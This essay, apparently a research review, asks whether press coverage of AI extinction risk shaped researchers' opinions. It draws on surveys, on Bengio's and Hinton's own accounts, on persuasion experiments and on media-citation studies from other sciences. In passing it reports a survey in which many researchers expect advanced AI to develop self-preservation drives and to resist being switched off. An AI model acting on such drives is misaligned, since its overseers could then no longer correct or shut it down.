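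The paper came out in March 2026, but the survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, so the finding describes opinion about a year after the 2023 wave and two years before the events of summer 2026. The sample came from people who had posted AI papers to a preprint server since 2020, including social scientists and researchers from other fields who use AI tools. Of these, 99,516 were invited by email. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. The 4,260 replies analysed are 4.3% of those invited, and 3,718 people gave a written answer to the question about their main worry.

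A researcher then sorted those answers into categories, placing some in two or three. Roughly 126 people (3.4%) gave answers in the existential risk category, about a third as many as in the most common category, malicious use (10.6%). The next most common were misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

Four related categories may also include similar fears: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One respondent in the safety category answered that general AI is approaching "but we are not ready in terms of safety". All five categories add up to 12%, which is an upper limit because some answers may appear in more than one category and some respondents were not thinking of anything like extinction. Any figure between 3% and 12% is defensible.

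UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes "Our survey suggests not", but the data do not support that. The team asked people for their greatest worry, and someone can be concerned about the existential threat without ranking it first.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers who answer both surveys, 300 put the probability of human extinction at 1% or less, 400 at 5%, and 300 at 20%. The median is 5%. When asked for their single greatest worry, nearly all of them name fake videos, lost jobs or criminals with better tools, because they regard these as certain or already under way, and 30 name extinction. One team reports that the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of human extinction, and the other reports that 3% of researchers have it as their main worry. Both reports are accurate, because people can take a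 risk seriously without ranking it first, just as most people who insure their homes against fire would not name fire as their greatest worry.

A low count on the UCL survey's open question need not mean that researchers are indifferent to an issue. Privacy got 4.0% on that question and training data 1.1%, but when researchers selected from a list of possible harms, the use of people's data without consent was among the top three.

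The 3% is harder to reconcile with the *mean* in the AI Impacts survey, which was 16.2%. If half of the respondents gave 5% or less, they contributed at most 2.5 points to that mean, so the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Someone who really believes there is a one-in-four chance of human extinction or something comparable might be expected to mention it when asked for their greatest worry. Perhaps the people with high estimates were thinking of a distant future, blamed malicious users and so ended up in another category, or typed a number without much conviction. The two teams also surveyed different groups, and researchers who worry about extinction may have been more eager to answer AI Impacts. These explanations are all plausible, and we cannot tell from the two surveys which are correct.

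The 3% is suggestive evidence about the press. A year of heavy coverage had evidently not made extinction the leading worry of most AI researchers. But O'Donovan and colleagues have no earlier round for comparison, so the share could have tripled from 1% in 2022 or halved from 6%.

Some of the answers look like objections to coverage. More people named public misunderstanding of AI (5.4%) or hype (5.1%) than named existential risk. One complained that people either overhype AI or treat it as evil, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Of the researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence was not inevitable, 10% named hype, compared with 2% of those who thought it was. The pattern was reversed for existential risk and alignment, with 1% of the first group and 5% of the second. These researchers seem to have interpreted what they read according to what they already expected of the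 technology.

The UCL team also asked researchers to weigh AI's benefits against its risks. 87% thought the benefits outweighed or matched the risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. Someone could think the benefits outweigh the risks and still see a 5% chance of disaster, if they expected large benefits in the other 95% of cases. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, the largest group (41%) saw both high risks and high benefits. Bao and colleagues also examined whether scientists' perceptions were associated with how much news they consumed, which addresses press influence much more directly than most surveys do. An association would not show which caused the other, because people who worry about AI have a reason to follow news about it.

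### Familiarity and concern

Field wanted to know why experts disagree so much about AI risk. After the 2023 wave of coverage, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 replied. About two thirds of the respondents were academics. Field recorded their existing views before giving them anything to read, then tested some arguments on them in the second half of the survey.

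Respondents were divided on nearly everything except whether catastrophic risk deserves researchers' attention. Field defined artificial general intelligence as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research, and 42% agreed that it was too far away to be worth worrying about. About a third (35%) thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, and 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Only 17% thought safety work often slowed important progress and wasted time.

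The answers tended to come in two bundles. People who regarded AI as a controllable tool also thought that the risks were overstated and that an off switch would work, and they wanted general AI sooner. People who regarded it as a potentially uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation and wanted more caution. Members of the first group knew less about the theory of AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem itself. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but the detailed results imply that at least 37% knew a little about it.)

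Researchers may be unworried because they haven't met the arguments, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about the subject than people who find the premise silly. The safety researchers were by far the most concerned and the most familiar with the terms, but Field had recruited most of them through a single fellowship in Cambridge. Their figures seem to describe only seven people, because each of their nine average scores is a whole number of sevenths.

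The researchers' ignorance matters more to the question of press influence than the correlation does. Extinction had been on the cover of TIME and in politicians' speeches, yet most of these machine learning researchers could not have explained one of the central arguments for taking it seriously. If coverage changed their minds, it must have done so by some means other than that argument, such as the authority of Hinton and Bengio. They may also have paid little attention to the coverage.

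### What researchers feared a year before the 2026 wave

In August and September 2025, almost exactly a year before the coverage of September 2026, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had recently worked at leading AI companies, and most of the rest were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

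That was the main concern in the statement that more than a thousand company employees signed in July 2026. The interviewees also raised the fear, which later made headlines, that progress would speed up out of public view. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities increasingly for their own use. By a stricter count in the results, 10 of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected this. In November 2026, Mills reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic were frightened of models their companies had not released.

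So some of the researchers closest to the technology held these worries well before the press took them up, which supports the view that coverage in 2026 reported an existing opinion. But this doesn't establish how common the opinion was. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 declined or did not answer. Of the 25 who took part, seven were chosen for their writing on self-improving AI or related ideas, eight from relevant conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Someone who has published on intelligence explosions and agrees to spend an hour discussing them is likely to think the subject matters, so the result of 20 out of 25 can't be generalized to all AI researchers.

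The academics in the group were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers, which could again reflect either inside knowledge or company culture. In the UCL survey a year earlier, researchers at firms were more likely than others to say that the public worried too much about AI. Many of those firms do not build the largest models, so the two results do not show that company researchers changed their minds.

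### A majority for slowing down

On 7 November 2026, two months after Coxon resigned, Digital Journal published *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). The article described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). Sandle took this as a sign that unease had spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners.

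This could be an important result, but Sandle's summary omits the sponsor, sample size, response rate and field dates, all of which matter here. A poll that closed in August would have come after the Hugging Face breach but before Coxon. One that opened in October would have reached researchers after weeks of stories about him, and after a major new model and a string of mathematical proofs. An invitation that mentioned catastrophic risk would also have attracted different respondents from one about the future of the profession.

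The closest earlier question came from a UCL team, which asked researchers in the summer of 2024 whether AI should be developed as quickly as possible. Those who believed that general AI was inevitable were more likely to be in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). But a researcher can oppose developing AI at top speed and still be happy with the present pace, so the UCL question does not measure support for slowing down and cannot serve as a baseline for the 2026 result. The 2026 figure also combines people who want a somewhat slower pace with people who want the work to end.

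A wish to slow down also doesn't show what someone thinks about extinction. A researcher who puts that risk at 1% might favour a slower pace because of lost jobs, cyberattacks or the power of a few companies. These concerns are much closer than extinction to the worries researchers listed for O'Donovan and colleagues in 2024.

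## What changes researchers' minds, from their own accounts and from experiments

Surveys can show whether opinion in a field changed, but they seldom show why. Some prominent researchers have publicly explained what changed their minds. A few teams have also run experiments in which they gave people an argument or a news story and measured its effect on their views.

### Bengio and Hinton on what moved them

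The day after the extinction statement came out in May 2023, the BBC reported on its website that Yoshua Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio replied in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he had never said this to anyone, and described how his views had changed.

He knew the argument years before it worried him much. He read Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* before publication, and it made him more aware that people might lose control of superhuman AI. He wrote that he understood this "intellectually" but still believed AI research was good for society on balance. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

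After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 was visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to build into neural networks. He now put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He said a talk that Geoffrey Hinton gave in Cambridge that May also influenced him. Hinton had argued that a machine using only the principles of human intelligence would still end up superhuman, because computers can pass knowledge to one another far faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits a second. As his concern grew, Bengio read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

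Hinton also cites a language model. He told Lazarus of The Spectator that he had "always kind of ignored" the threat to humanity's existence until Google's PaLM explained why a joke was funny. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown reports a more theoretical reason that Hinton gave at a conference in May 2023. Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. But he said that when one copy of a model learns something, every other copy can have it at once, whereas teaching another person quantum mechanics is long and painful. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he said the idea that digital intelligence might simply be better than biological intelligence made him nervous in early 2023.

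Both men give technical reasons, and Bengio also cites a book and a colleague's talk. He mentions the press only to correct it. This seems better explained by a common cause behind both press coverage and expert opinion than by journalists persuading experts. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a similar order of events for the wider debate, in which ChatGPT brought interest and investment into AI, and the faster development that followed made people worry.

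Russell is harder to classify because he was supplying arguments well before 2023. The unexpected progress he described to Khatchadourian explains why his colleagues might have become more worried, but not what first worried Russell.

### Sceptics who looked at the same systems

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, rated the new models' abilities much lower than Hinton did, though both were judging much the same technology. Hinton told the television programme 60 Minutes that neural networks had taken about fifty years to work well. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus called "work well" a tendentious claim because the systems still made random mistakes and nobody could trust them.

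Marcus does take some AI dangers seriously. In spring 2023 he argued on CNBC for a six-month pause in AI development. A researcher can think a system is unintelligent and still want companies to stop and check it, so a reporter who describes Marcus as unworried has misunderstood him.

Coverage prompted both replies, Bengio's to a headline and Marcus's to a broadcast. Alarming books and essays can also prompt replies. El Louadi (2025) wrote *Humanity in the Age of AI* to rebut two works published that year, the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They changed what he wrote about but clearly didn't persuade him.

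One arts and humanities scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contained "wonderful stories" that made the dangers of superhuman AI very easy to talk about. The scholar doubted that the dangers that were easiest to discuss were necessarily the greatest. This influence is close to agenda-setting without persuasion, though the stories came from books rather than the press.

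### Why recollections are weak evidence

People are bad at reporting what influenced them. Scientists have an incentive to remember a surprising experiment and forget a magazine cover, because only the experiment is a respectable reason to change their minds. Bengio acknowledged that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his own thinking.

Researchers' accounts of why they changed their minds also vary from one telling to another. TIME reported that Bengio had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which sounds more sudden than the search for failures he described in his own post. The New York Times reported that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely, but in an oral history for the University of Edinburgh, he said he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to give a warning. He may also have exaggerated how much he had ignored the danger, since he had already expressed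 doubts about controlling AI to Khatchadourian in 2015.

The same problem affects evidence about how people come to work on AI safety, because the cause they name depends on which step they are asked about. Bengio wrote in a second post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade. If he were asked in a recruitment survey when he first took an interest, he would say around 2013. If he were asked what taught him the argument, he might name Russell's book, and if he were asked what made him change course, he would presumably say ChatGPT.

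Recruits' stories also leave out everyone who was not recruited. Suppose 1,000 students read the same alarming feature and ten go into safety research. All ten may sincerely say that the article started them off. But if eight would have heard the same argument from a friend within a year and joined anyway, the article added only two people to the field. Interviews with the ten could not reveal this, and the other 990 would probably not be interviewed. Recruits' stories can also understate an article's influence, if it made the subject seem respectable but readers later remembered only the technical paper that followed.

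### An evening at Harvard

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher knows what people saw and when. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The speaker, Nate Soares, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so he had a stake in the result. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, moderated.

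Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, people chose from seven ranges, such as 20–40%, to give the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

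The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The pattern beneath that average is more interesting:

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 points |

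(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The more people already knew of the arguments, the less likely the evening was to raise their estimate. The groups had started with similar estimates, so a lower starting point does not explain why newcomers' estimates rose more often.

The sample of experts is too small to show that the book persuades beginners and puts off experts. Only two experts moved down, and if each was equally likely to move up or down, both would move down a quarter of the time. None of the ten experts moved up, but that is also weak evidence. If experts were exactly as persuadable as those who had heard "a great deal", of whom 22% moved up, a group of ten would still contain no upward movers about one time in twelve.

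The word "expert" is also misleading here. Kestin and Soares asked people how much they had heard or read about arguments for existential risk, and "expert level" was the highest option. They did not ask whether anyone worked on AI, so the "experts" could have included a well-read retired lawyer but not a leading machine learning researcher who had never followed the debate and chose "a little". They also asked the question only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much people thought they knew.

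Kestin and Soares had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the talk. Some people might have changed their answers just because they saw the question again, and others may have felt they were expected to give a higher number. Anonymous polling reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it. These effects could be stronger among newcomers, who had less reason to be attached to their first answer.

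The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an evening event about a book with that title are already interested, and many already agree. The study is decent evidence that a live discussion can shift sympathetic newcomers' views for at least an hour.

### Four readings for researchers

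Field ran an experiment on people who unquestionably worked in AI. Partway through the survey, each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings: Russell's summary of the fear of misaligned AI; Bill Joy's older essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which is mostly about other technologies; and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, used as the baseline, was a WIRED news story about blocking malicious uses of AI that didn't discuss existential risk.

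Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned on average, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's piece the most plausible and convincing, but it did not change their ratings measurably more than the other pieces did. Field suggests that researchers hold firm worldviews and may become defensive.

The written comments partly support this. Three respondents drew on objections they already held. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", another objected that anyone with a scientific brain knows not to extrapolate from a set of data points, and a third was reminded of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's habit of doing so.

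However, the experiment was too small to show that researchers are hard to persuade. Only 87 of the 111 respondents got past the reading, which leaves about 22 for each passage. With groups that small, a comparison of final ratings could reliably detect a difference between two passages only if their readers ended up roughly a full point apart on the five-point scale. Comparing people with their own earlier answers helps, but could still miss a modest effect.

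Field compared arguments for worrying with an ordinary technology news story that avoided existential risk. That story was the study's only news article, so the result doesn't show what effect a frightening one would have had.

Field drew the nine statements from an earlier project by Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts around March 2022, well before ChatGPT. Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk and asked the experts to respond. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews to find the most common objections. According to Field, Gates reported that machine learning researchers preferred material written by their peers for a machine learning audience, with more technical content and less philosophy.

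A newspaper feature about extinction is almost the opposite of that. If Gates is right, the coverage most likely to affect researchers is an interview with someone like Hinton, which at least features a person they respect. But the response to Russell's excerpt shows that preferring a text is different from being persuaded by it.

### News stories tested on the public

Researchers have tested actual news items mostly on the general public. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of AI risk, tested seven items on 350 American adults, 50 per item. The items included a CNN interview with Russell, Marcus's appearance on CNBC and Eliezer Yudkowsky's call in TIME to shut down AI development.

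Every item raised average concern, by between 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (a Fox News video) and 1.5 points (CNN and The Economist). Yudkowsky's article produced the largest rise in the average estimated chance of extinction, 11 percentage points. Another TIME essay, co-written by Otto Barten, who runs the Observatory, was among the least effective at about 4 points, and the Observatory deserves some credit for publishing that result.

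The Observatory thought trusted outlets were more persuasive, since people trusted Fox News less than the others and its items did worse on several measures. But each outlet had run a different story with different guests, so trust is only one possible explanation. There was again no control group, and people took the second survey right after watching a video about AI wiping out humanity, when AI would naturally come to mind as a threat.

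Before seeing any item, 6.9% of participants in December 2022 and 12.3% in April 2023 named AI, without prompting, as a possible cause of human extinction. (The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%.) The Observatory attributes the rise to the surge in coverage around ChatGPT. At least 80% of the April participants knew of ChatGPT, so direct experience could also have contributed.

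Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used a much stronger design. They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential threats from AI, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, while a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not tone.

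The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, a small but fairly consistent effect. This is well below the smallest difference Field could have detected between groups of readers, so researchers might be just as responsive as the public, and Field's test could still have missed it.

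Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as critics such as Lennard argue. They found no consistent evidence that it does. In the second experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points out of ten lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for running many tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

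*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this is evidence against distraction in individuals, but doesn't settle whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. That seems right, and it matters more for researchers than for the public, because a person can worry about two problems at once, while a grant committee that spends money on one has less for the other.

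People can also believe AI poses a serious risk without making it a priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a mid-2026 poll of 3,008 registered American voters, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% placed it among their two most important issues. The surveys of AI researchers show a similar gap. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), some of whom work in advocacy, concluded that messages about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern rose more when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health.

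### How American opinion split

Polls track opinion over years of real coverage, but they don't control what people see, as experiments can. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Liberals and conservatives had the same chatbots to try and the same incidents to react to, but only liberals became more concerned, which is evidence against the idea that technical progress alone drives worry. What people read, which politicians they trust and whom they want to regulate companies probably affected how they interpreted those events. By autumn 2026, politicians were giving voters cues about AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports that the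 Trump administration rejected calls for a slowdown and that Democrats used this against it in the midterm campaign. In an early October poll that Hendrix cites, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

The YouGov comparison can't separate the effect of news coverage from that of those political cues, which mostly reach people through the news. Some of the change may also come from shifts in who identifies with each political group. If worried conservatives stopped calling themselves conservative between 2023 and 2026, the conservative figure could stay flat even while individuals grew more concerned. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's (2026) AI panel could be used to check for this, because it surveyed the same 1,241 adults in February and March and again in June and July.

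Public opinion on the subject also shifts easily with wording. Hendrix lists two polls from the second half of September 2026 that asked what AI companies should do. In the CBS News poll, 55% wanted them to slow down or stop. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 77% did, but Quinnipiac had offered stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", which makes either option sound more reasonable. Concern can also change quickly. YouGov (2025) found that the share of Americans worried about AI ending the human race rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, a change only slightly larger than sampling error could produce.

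### From lay readers to experts

There is some reason to think that researchers respond to coverage as other people do. Expertise is narrow, and most of Field's respondents knew little about the theory behind the warnings. Working in the technology industry doesn't seem to make people less worried either. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 43% of Americans who had ever worked in the industry were concerned that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all Americans. But many people in the industry have never trained a model, so the result may not hold for AI researchers.

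Direct experience of AI affects people differently. In YouGov's June 2025 survey, 51% of people who used AI tools at least weekly expected AI to have a positive effect on society, about twice the share among Americans in general. But Hinton and Bengio used the same kind of tools and became frightened. Experts have more evidence of their own to weigh against a news story, and that evidence may make them more or less worried than the story would.

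Headlines probably affect researchers less than they affected the public in the headline experiments. Many participants had thought little about AI and extinction, so five headlines could be a noticeable share of everything they had ever read on the subject. A machine learning researcher in 2026 has seen hundreds, so one more would probably do very little, which is consistent with the pattern at Harvard. Coverage could still have influenced that researcher years earlier, through the first few articles, and an experiment that starts now would not detect that influence.

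These experiments also measured people's responses within minutes, and Bengio's account suggests that this could miss the most important kind of influence on an expert. If someone had tested him on the day he finished Russell's book, he would have reported more awareness of the danger but the same confidence that AI research was on a good course. A few years later, ChatGPT gave him a reason to take the argument seriously. A news story could work just as slowly, by giving a researcher an argument that seems remote until a new model makes it feel urgent.

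## What other sciences show about the press's effect on scientists

Medicine, chemistry and ecology offer better evidence than AI does on whether public media reach working scientists. Researchers in those fields have found or created cases where some findings got publicity and similar ones did not, then looked at what scientists did next. Nearly all of these studies measure attention rather than belief, usually by counting citations. A researcher can cite a paper to reject it, or worry about extinction for years without citing anything on the subject.

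### The strike at The New York Times

Papers that make the news get more citations on average. Times Higher Education's *Research covered in mainstream media ‘gets more citations’* describes one study that found a "strong positive association" but could not establish which caused which. Journalists may be good at picking papers that would have succeeded anyway, an idea known as the earmark hypothesis. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that both kinds of media favour novel papers and papers that go on to collect many citations, which would be expected whether journalists were recognising good papers or their coverage was causing the citations.

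A newspaper strike allowed the sociologist David Phillips and colleagues (1991) to test whether press coverage increases a paper's citations or newspapers just pick papers that scientists would cite anyway. They first compared papers that the New England Journal of Medicine published in 1979 and The New York Times reported with papers of the same type, from the same issues, that the Times had ignored. According to UCSD (1991), Phillips's university, the reported papers received 73% more citations in the first year and significantly more in each of the ten years after publication.

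They then turned to 1978, when a strike stopped sales of the Times for 12 weeks. The newspaper still produced a reduced "edition of record", so reporters went on choosing medical papers and writing about them, but the public couldn't buy it. If the papers covered in 1979 were cited more because of whatever quality attracts Times reporters, and not because of the publicity, the papers chosen during the strike should have been cited more too. Dunwoody, in *Research on Reporting*, says the papers chosen during the strike received no more citations than those the Times had passed over.

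Suppose the papers that reporters choose would get *s* times as many citations as the others on merit alone, and publicity multiplies that by *p*. In 1979 the ratio between the two groups was *s* × *p* = 1.73. During the strike it was *s*, which was about 1, so *p* must be about 1.73. If *s* had been 1.3, publicity would have accounted for only a 33% increase.

The university overstated the result when it announced that the strike disproved the earmark hypothesis. Twelve weeks is about 12 issues of a weekly journal, so the strike sample may have been too small to reveal a modest advantage in the quality of the papers the Times chose. The comparison is also fair only if reporters chose papers the same way for an edition nobody would read. If they took less care, the strike picks were worse than usual, and the comparison exaggerates the effect of publicity. It understates that effect if the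 smaller edition made them choosier. Other media often followed the Times, so the 73% probably includes the effect of their coverage too.

Phillips and colleagues checked some other explanations. The gap remained when they reduced the influence of papers with very high or very low citation counts. It grew to 92.7% when they counted only citations in five leading journals, so the extra citations did not come mainly from obscure journals.

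Publicity might have worked by making scientists aware of a paper, or by making them think it was important. Dunwoody favours the second explanation. She describes a sociologist, Laurel Richardson Walum, whose conference paper led to a Times story. Other sociologists then sent Walum more requests for information than any other group, including journalists, and the paper got far more attention in her field than work she considered more important.

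In 1978 a doctor could learn about a paper from a newspaper before the journal arrived in the post. An AI researcher in 2026 can read a paper online within hours of its release and has usually heard about a new model well before reading about it in a newspaper, so the press adds much less technical news. Coverage could still make a topic seem important. A front-page story about loss of control, for example, might persuade a researcher that a subject they already knew about had become respectable. The surveys of AI researchers barely measured this kind of agenda-setting.

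### British and Italian newspapers

Newspaper strikes that allow such a comparison are rare. *Any publicity is better than none* (Fanelli, 2012) instead compared coverage in two languages. Almost all active scientists can read English, but relatively few can read Italian. If publicity causes citations, a story in a British newspaper should raise a paper's citations more than one in an Italian newspaper. If newspapers only pick out good papers, and journalists in both countries choose equally well, the language should not matter.

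Fanelli compared two groups of papers published in Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. The first had appeared in 2008 and 2009 and been reported by any of five British or three Italian newspapers. The second was a random sample of 150 papers, after removing any that had made the news. He counted citations in April 2012, excluding self-citations.

British coverage was associated with a large increase in citations, and Italian coverage with a small one that could have been due to chance. Fanelli reports the increases as 63% and 16%, but these are coefficients on a logarithmic scale. Converting them (*e*^0.63 is about 1.88) gives increases of 88% and 17%. The raw averages are consistent with the converted British figure, since papers that only British newspapers covered averaged 38 citations, compared with about 20 for papers that no newspaper in the study covered.

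That fits the publicity explanation well, though the gap between the two countries is only about as large as its margin of error. The second half of the argument is weaker. Fanelli found that papers covered in Italian newspapers drew a larger share of their citations from Italian scientists, and thought that little besides local publicity could explain it. But Italian newspapers also preferred research with Italian authors, and Italian scientists may be more likely to know and cite their compatriots. His model did not adjust for the authors' nationality. Papers covered in Italian newspapers also drew a larger share of their citations from British scientists, which is hard to explain by publicity because few British scientists probably read those newspapers.

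The language comparison suggests that a story about AI in an English-language outlet could reach researchers worldwide, but it doesn't show whether they would agree with the story. The newspapers in Fanelli's sample were reporting published findings, most of them in biology, and didn't have to persuade anyone of a disputed forecast.

### An experiment with Wikipedia

A randomised trial avoids the problem of journalists' judgement because chance decides what gets published. For *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017), Thompson and Hanley ran one using Wikipedia instead of a newspaper. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not cover. In January 2015, Thompson and Hanley uploaded a random half and held back the rest.

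They needed a measure other than citations, since scientists who get an idea from Wikipedia hardly ever admit it in print. They looked instead at the wording of chemistry papers in journals from the publisher Elsevier, comparing papers from the six months before the upload with papers from a six-month window that began three months after it. For each pair of texts they calculated the cosine similarity,

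cos(*a*, *b*) = Σ*aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²),

where *aᵢ* and *bᵢ* measure how heavily each text uses word *i*. The result is 0% if they have no words in common and 100% if they use the same words in the same proportions.

As research topics change, scientific papers become less similar to any fixed text, and their similarity to the withheld articles fell by 0.026 percentage points. Similarity to the uploaded articles rose by 0.033 points relative to that decline. This is tiny next to an average similarity of about 1.5%, but most chemistry papers had nothing to do with any given article, and the effect was concentrated among the most closely related papers. Thompson and Hanley roughly estimate that each Wikipedia article influenced about 250 papers to some extent.

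The influence was strongest in the papers' introductions. Abstracts showed no clear effect, and among the other sections the influence was weakest in methods. Chemists seem to have used Wikipedia more to describe where their work fitted than to decide how to do it. However, a chemist may settle on a method long before publication, so measurements that ended nine months after the upload could easily have missed changes in experiments.

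Papers that the uploaded articles listed as references also received an estimated 91% more citations than those listed in the withheld articles. The effect was clear in two statistical models designed for counts but not in an ordinary linear regression. A second set of articles, on econometrics, got less than a thirtieth as many views as the chemistry articles, too few for a useful test. Thompson and Hanley put the econometrics results in an appendix.

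This is probably the cleanest evidence that material written for a general audience can change how specialists write. But the articles were dry summaries of established chemistry that readers had looked up. A magazine feature on AI and extinction reaches people who did not ask for it and makes a claim that many of them dispute. If it had a similar effect, researchers might start to mention existential risk in the opening paragraph of their papers but go on doing the same experiments. Counting mentions would then suggest a dramatic change in the field, even though its work had changed little and its beliefs perhaps not at all.

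People can also pick up ideas they did not look for. Journals email scientists invitations to review manuscripts, and the day an invitation goes out affects whether they see it but is unrelated to their interests. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) used weekend invitations as a natural experiment and found that incidental exposure to a manuscript could influence a scientist's later work. However, a journal's invitation comes with a professional endorsement that a news story lacks.

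### Tweeting about papers

Several teams have promoted randomly chosen papers on Twitter, now X, left similar papers alone, and reached conflicting conclusions. *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024) describes the earlier trials and adds the most carefully designed one.

| Papers came from | Papers in the trial | Promotion | Reported effect on citations |
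|---|---|---|---|
| A public health journal | 130 | Journal's blog, Facebook and Twitter | 4.11 against 3.65, not significant |
| Heart journals | 694 | Twitter, with a day of free access | 12% more |
| Two chest surgery journals | 112 | Tweets and retweets by surgeons | Gain of 3.1 against 0.7 in a year |
| A headache journal | 48 | Press releases, social media, news outlets and more | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
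| 11 life-science journals | 550 | One tweet by a well-known scientist | 7% to 12% more, not significant |

The most spectacular result, from the chest surgery journals, is also the least reliable. The publishing consultant Phil Davis looked for the 56 papers that the surgeons said they had tweeted and could find only 23 in their feeds for the period (Davis, 2020, *Intention to Tweet*). He then rebuilt the dataset from an appendix to an earlier paper and published a reanalysis in The Scholarly Kitchen (2020). The supposedly original research included 16 editorials. After a median of 2.4 years, the tweeted papers had 5.5 citations on average and the others 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The surgeons replied that they stood by their data (Davis, 2020, *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*).

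The trial in heart journals had problems too. Its preliminary report found a 43% increase in citations, but the final report found only 12%. Davis calculated in The Scholarly Kitchen (2022) that a trial of its size had only a 15% chance of detecting a difference of one citation per paper. When small trials do find an effect, they tend to exaggerate it, because only large estimates reach significance. A later correction for how widely citation counts vary made the 12% increase statistically insignificant, and the day of free access could account for some of it.

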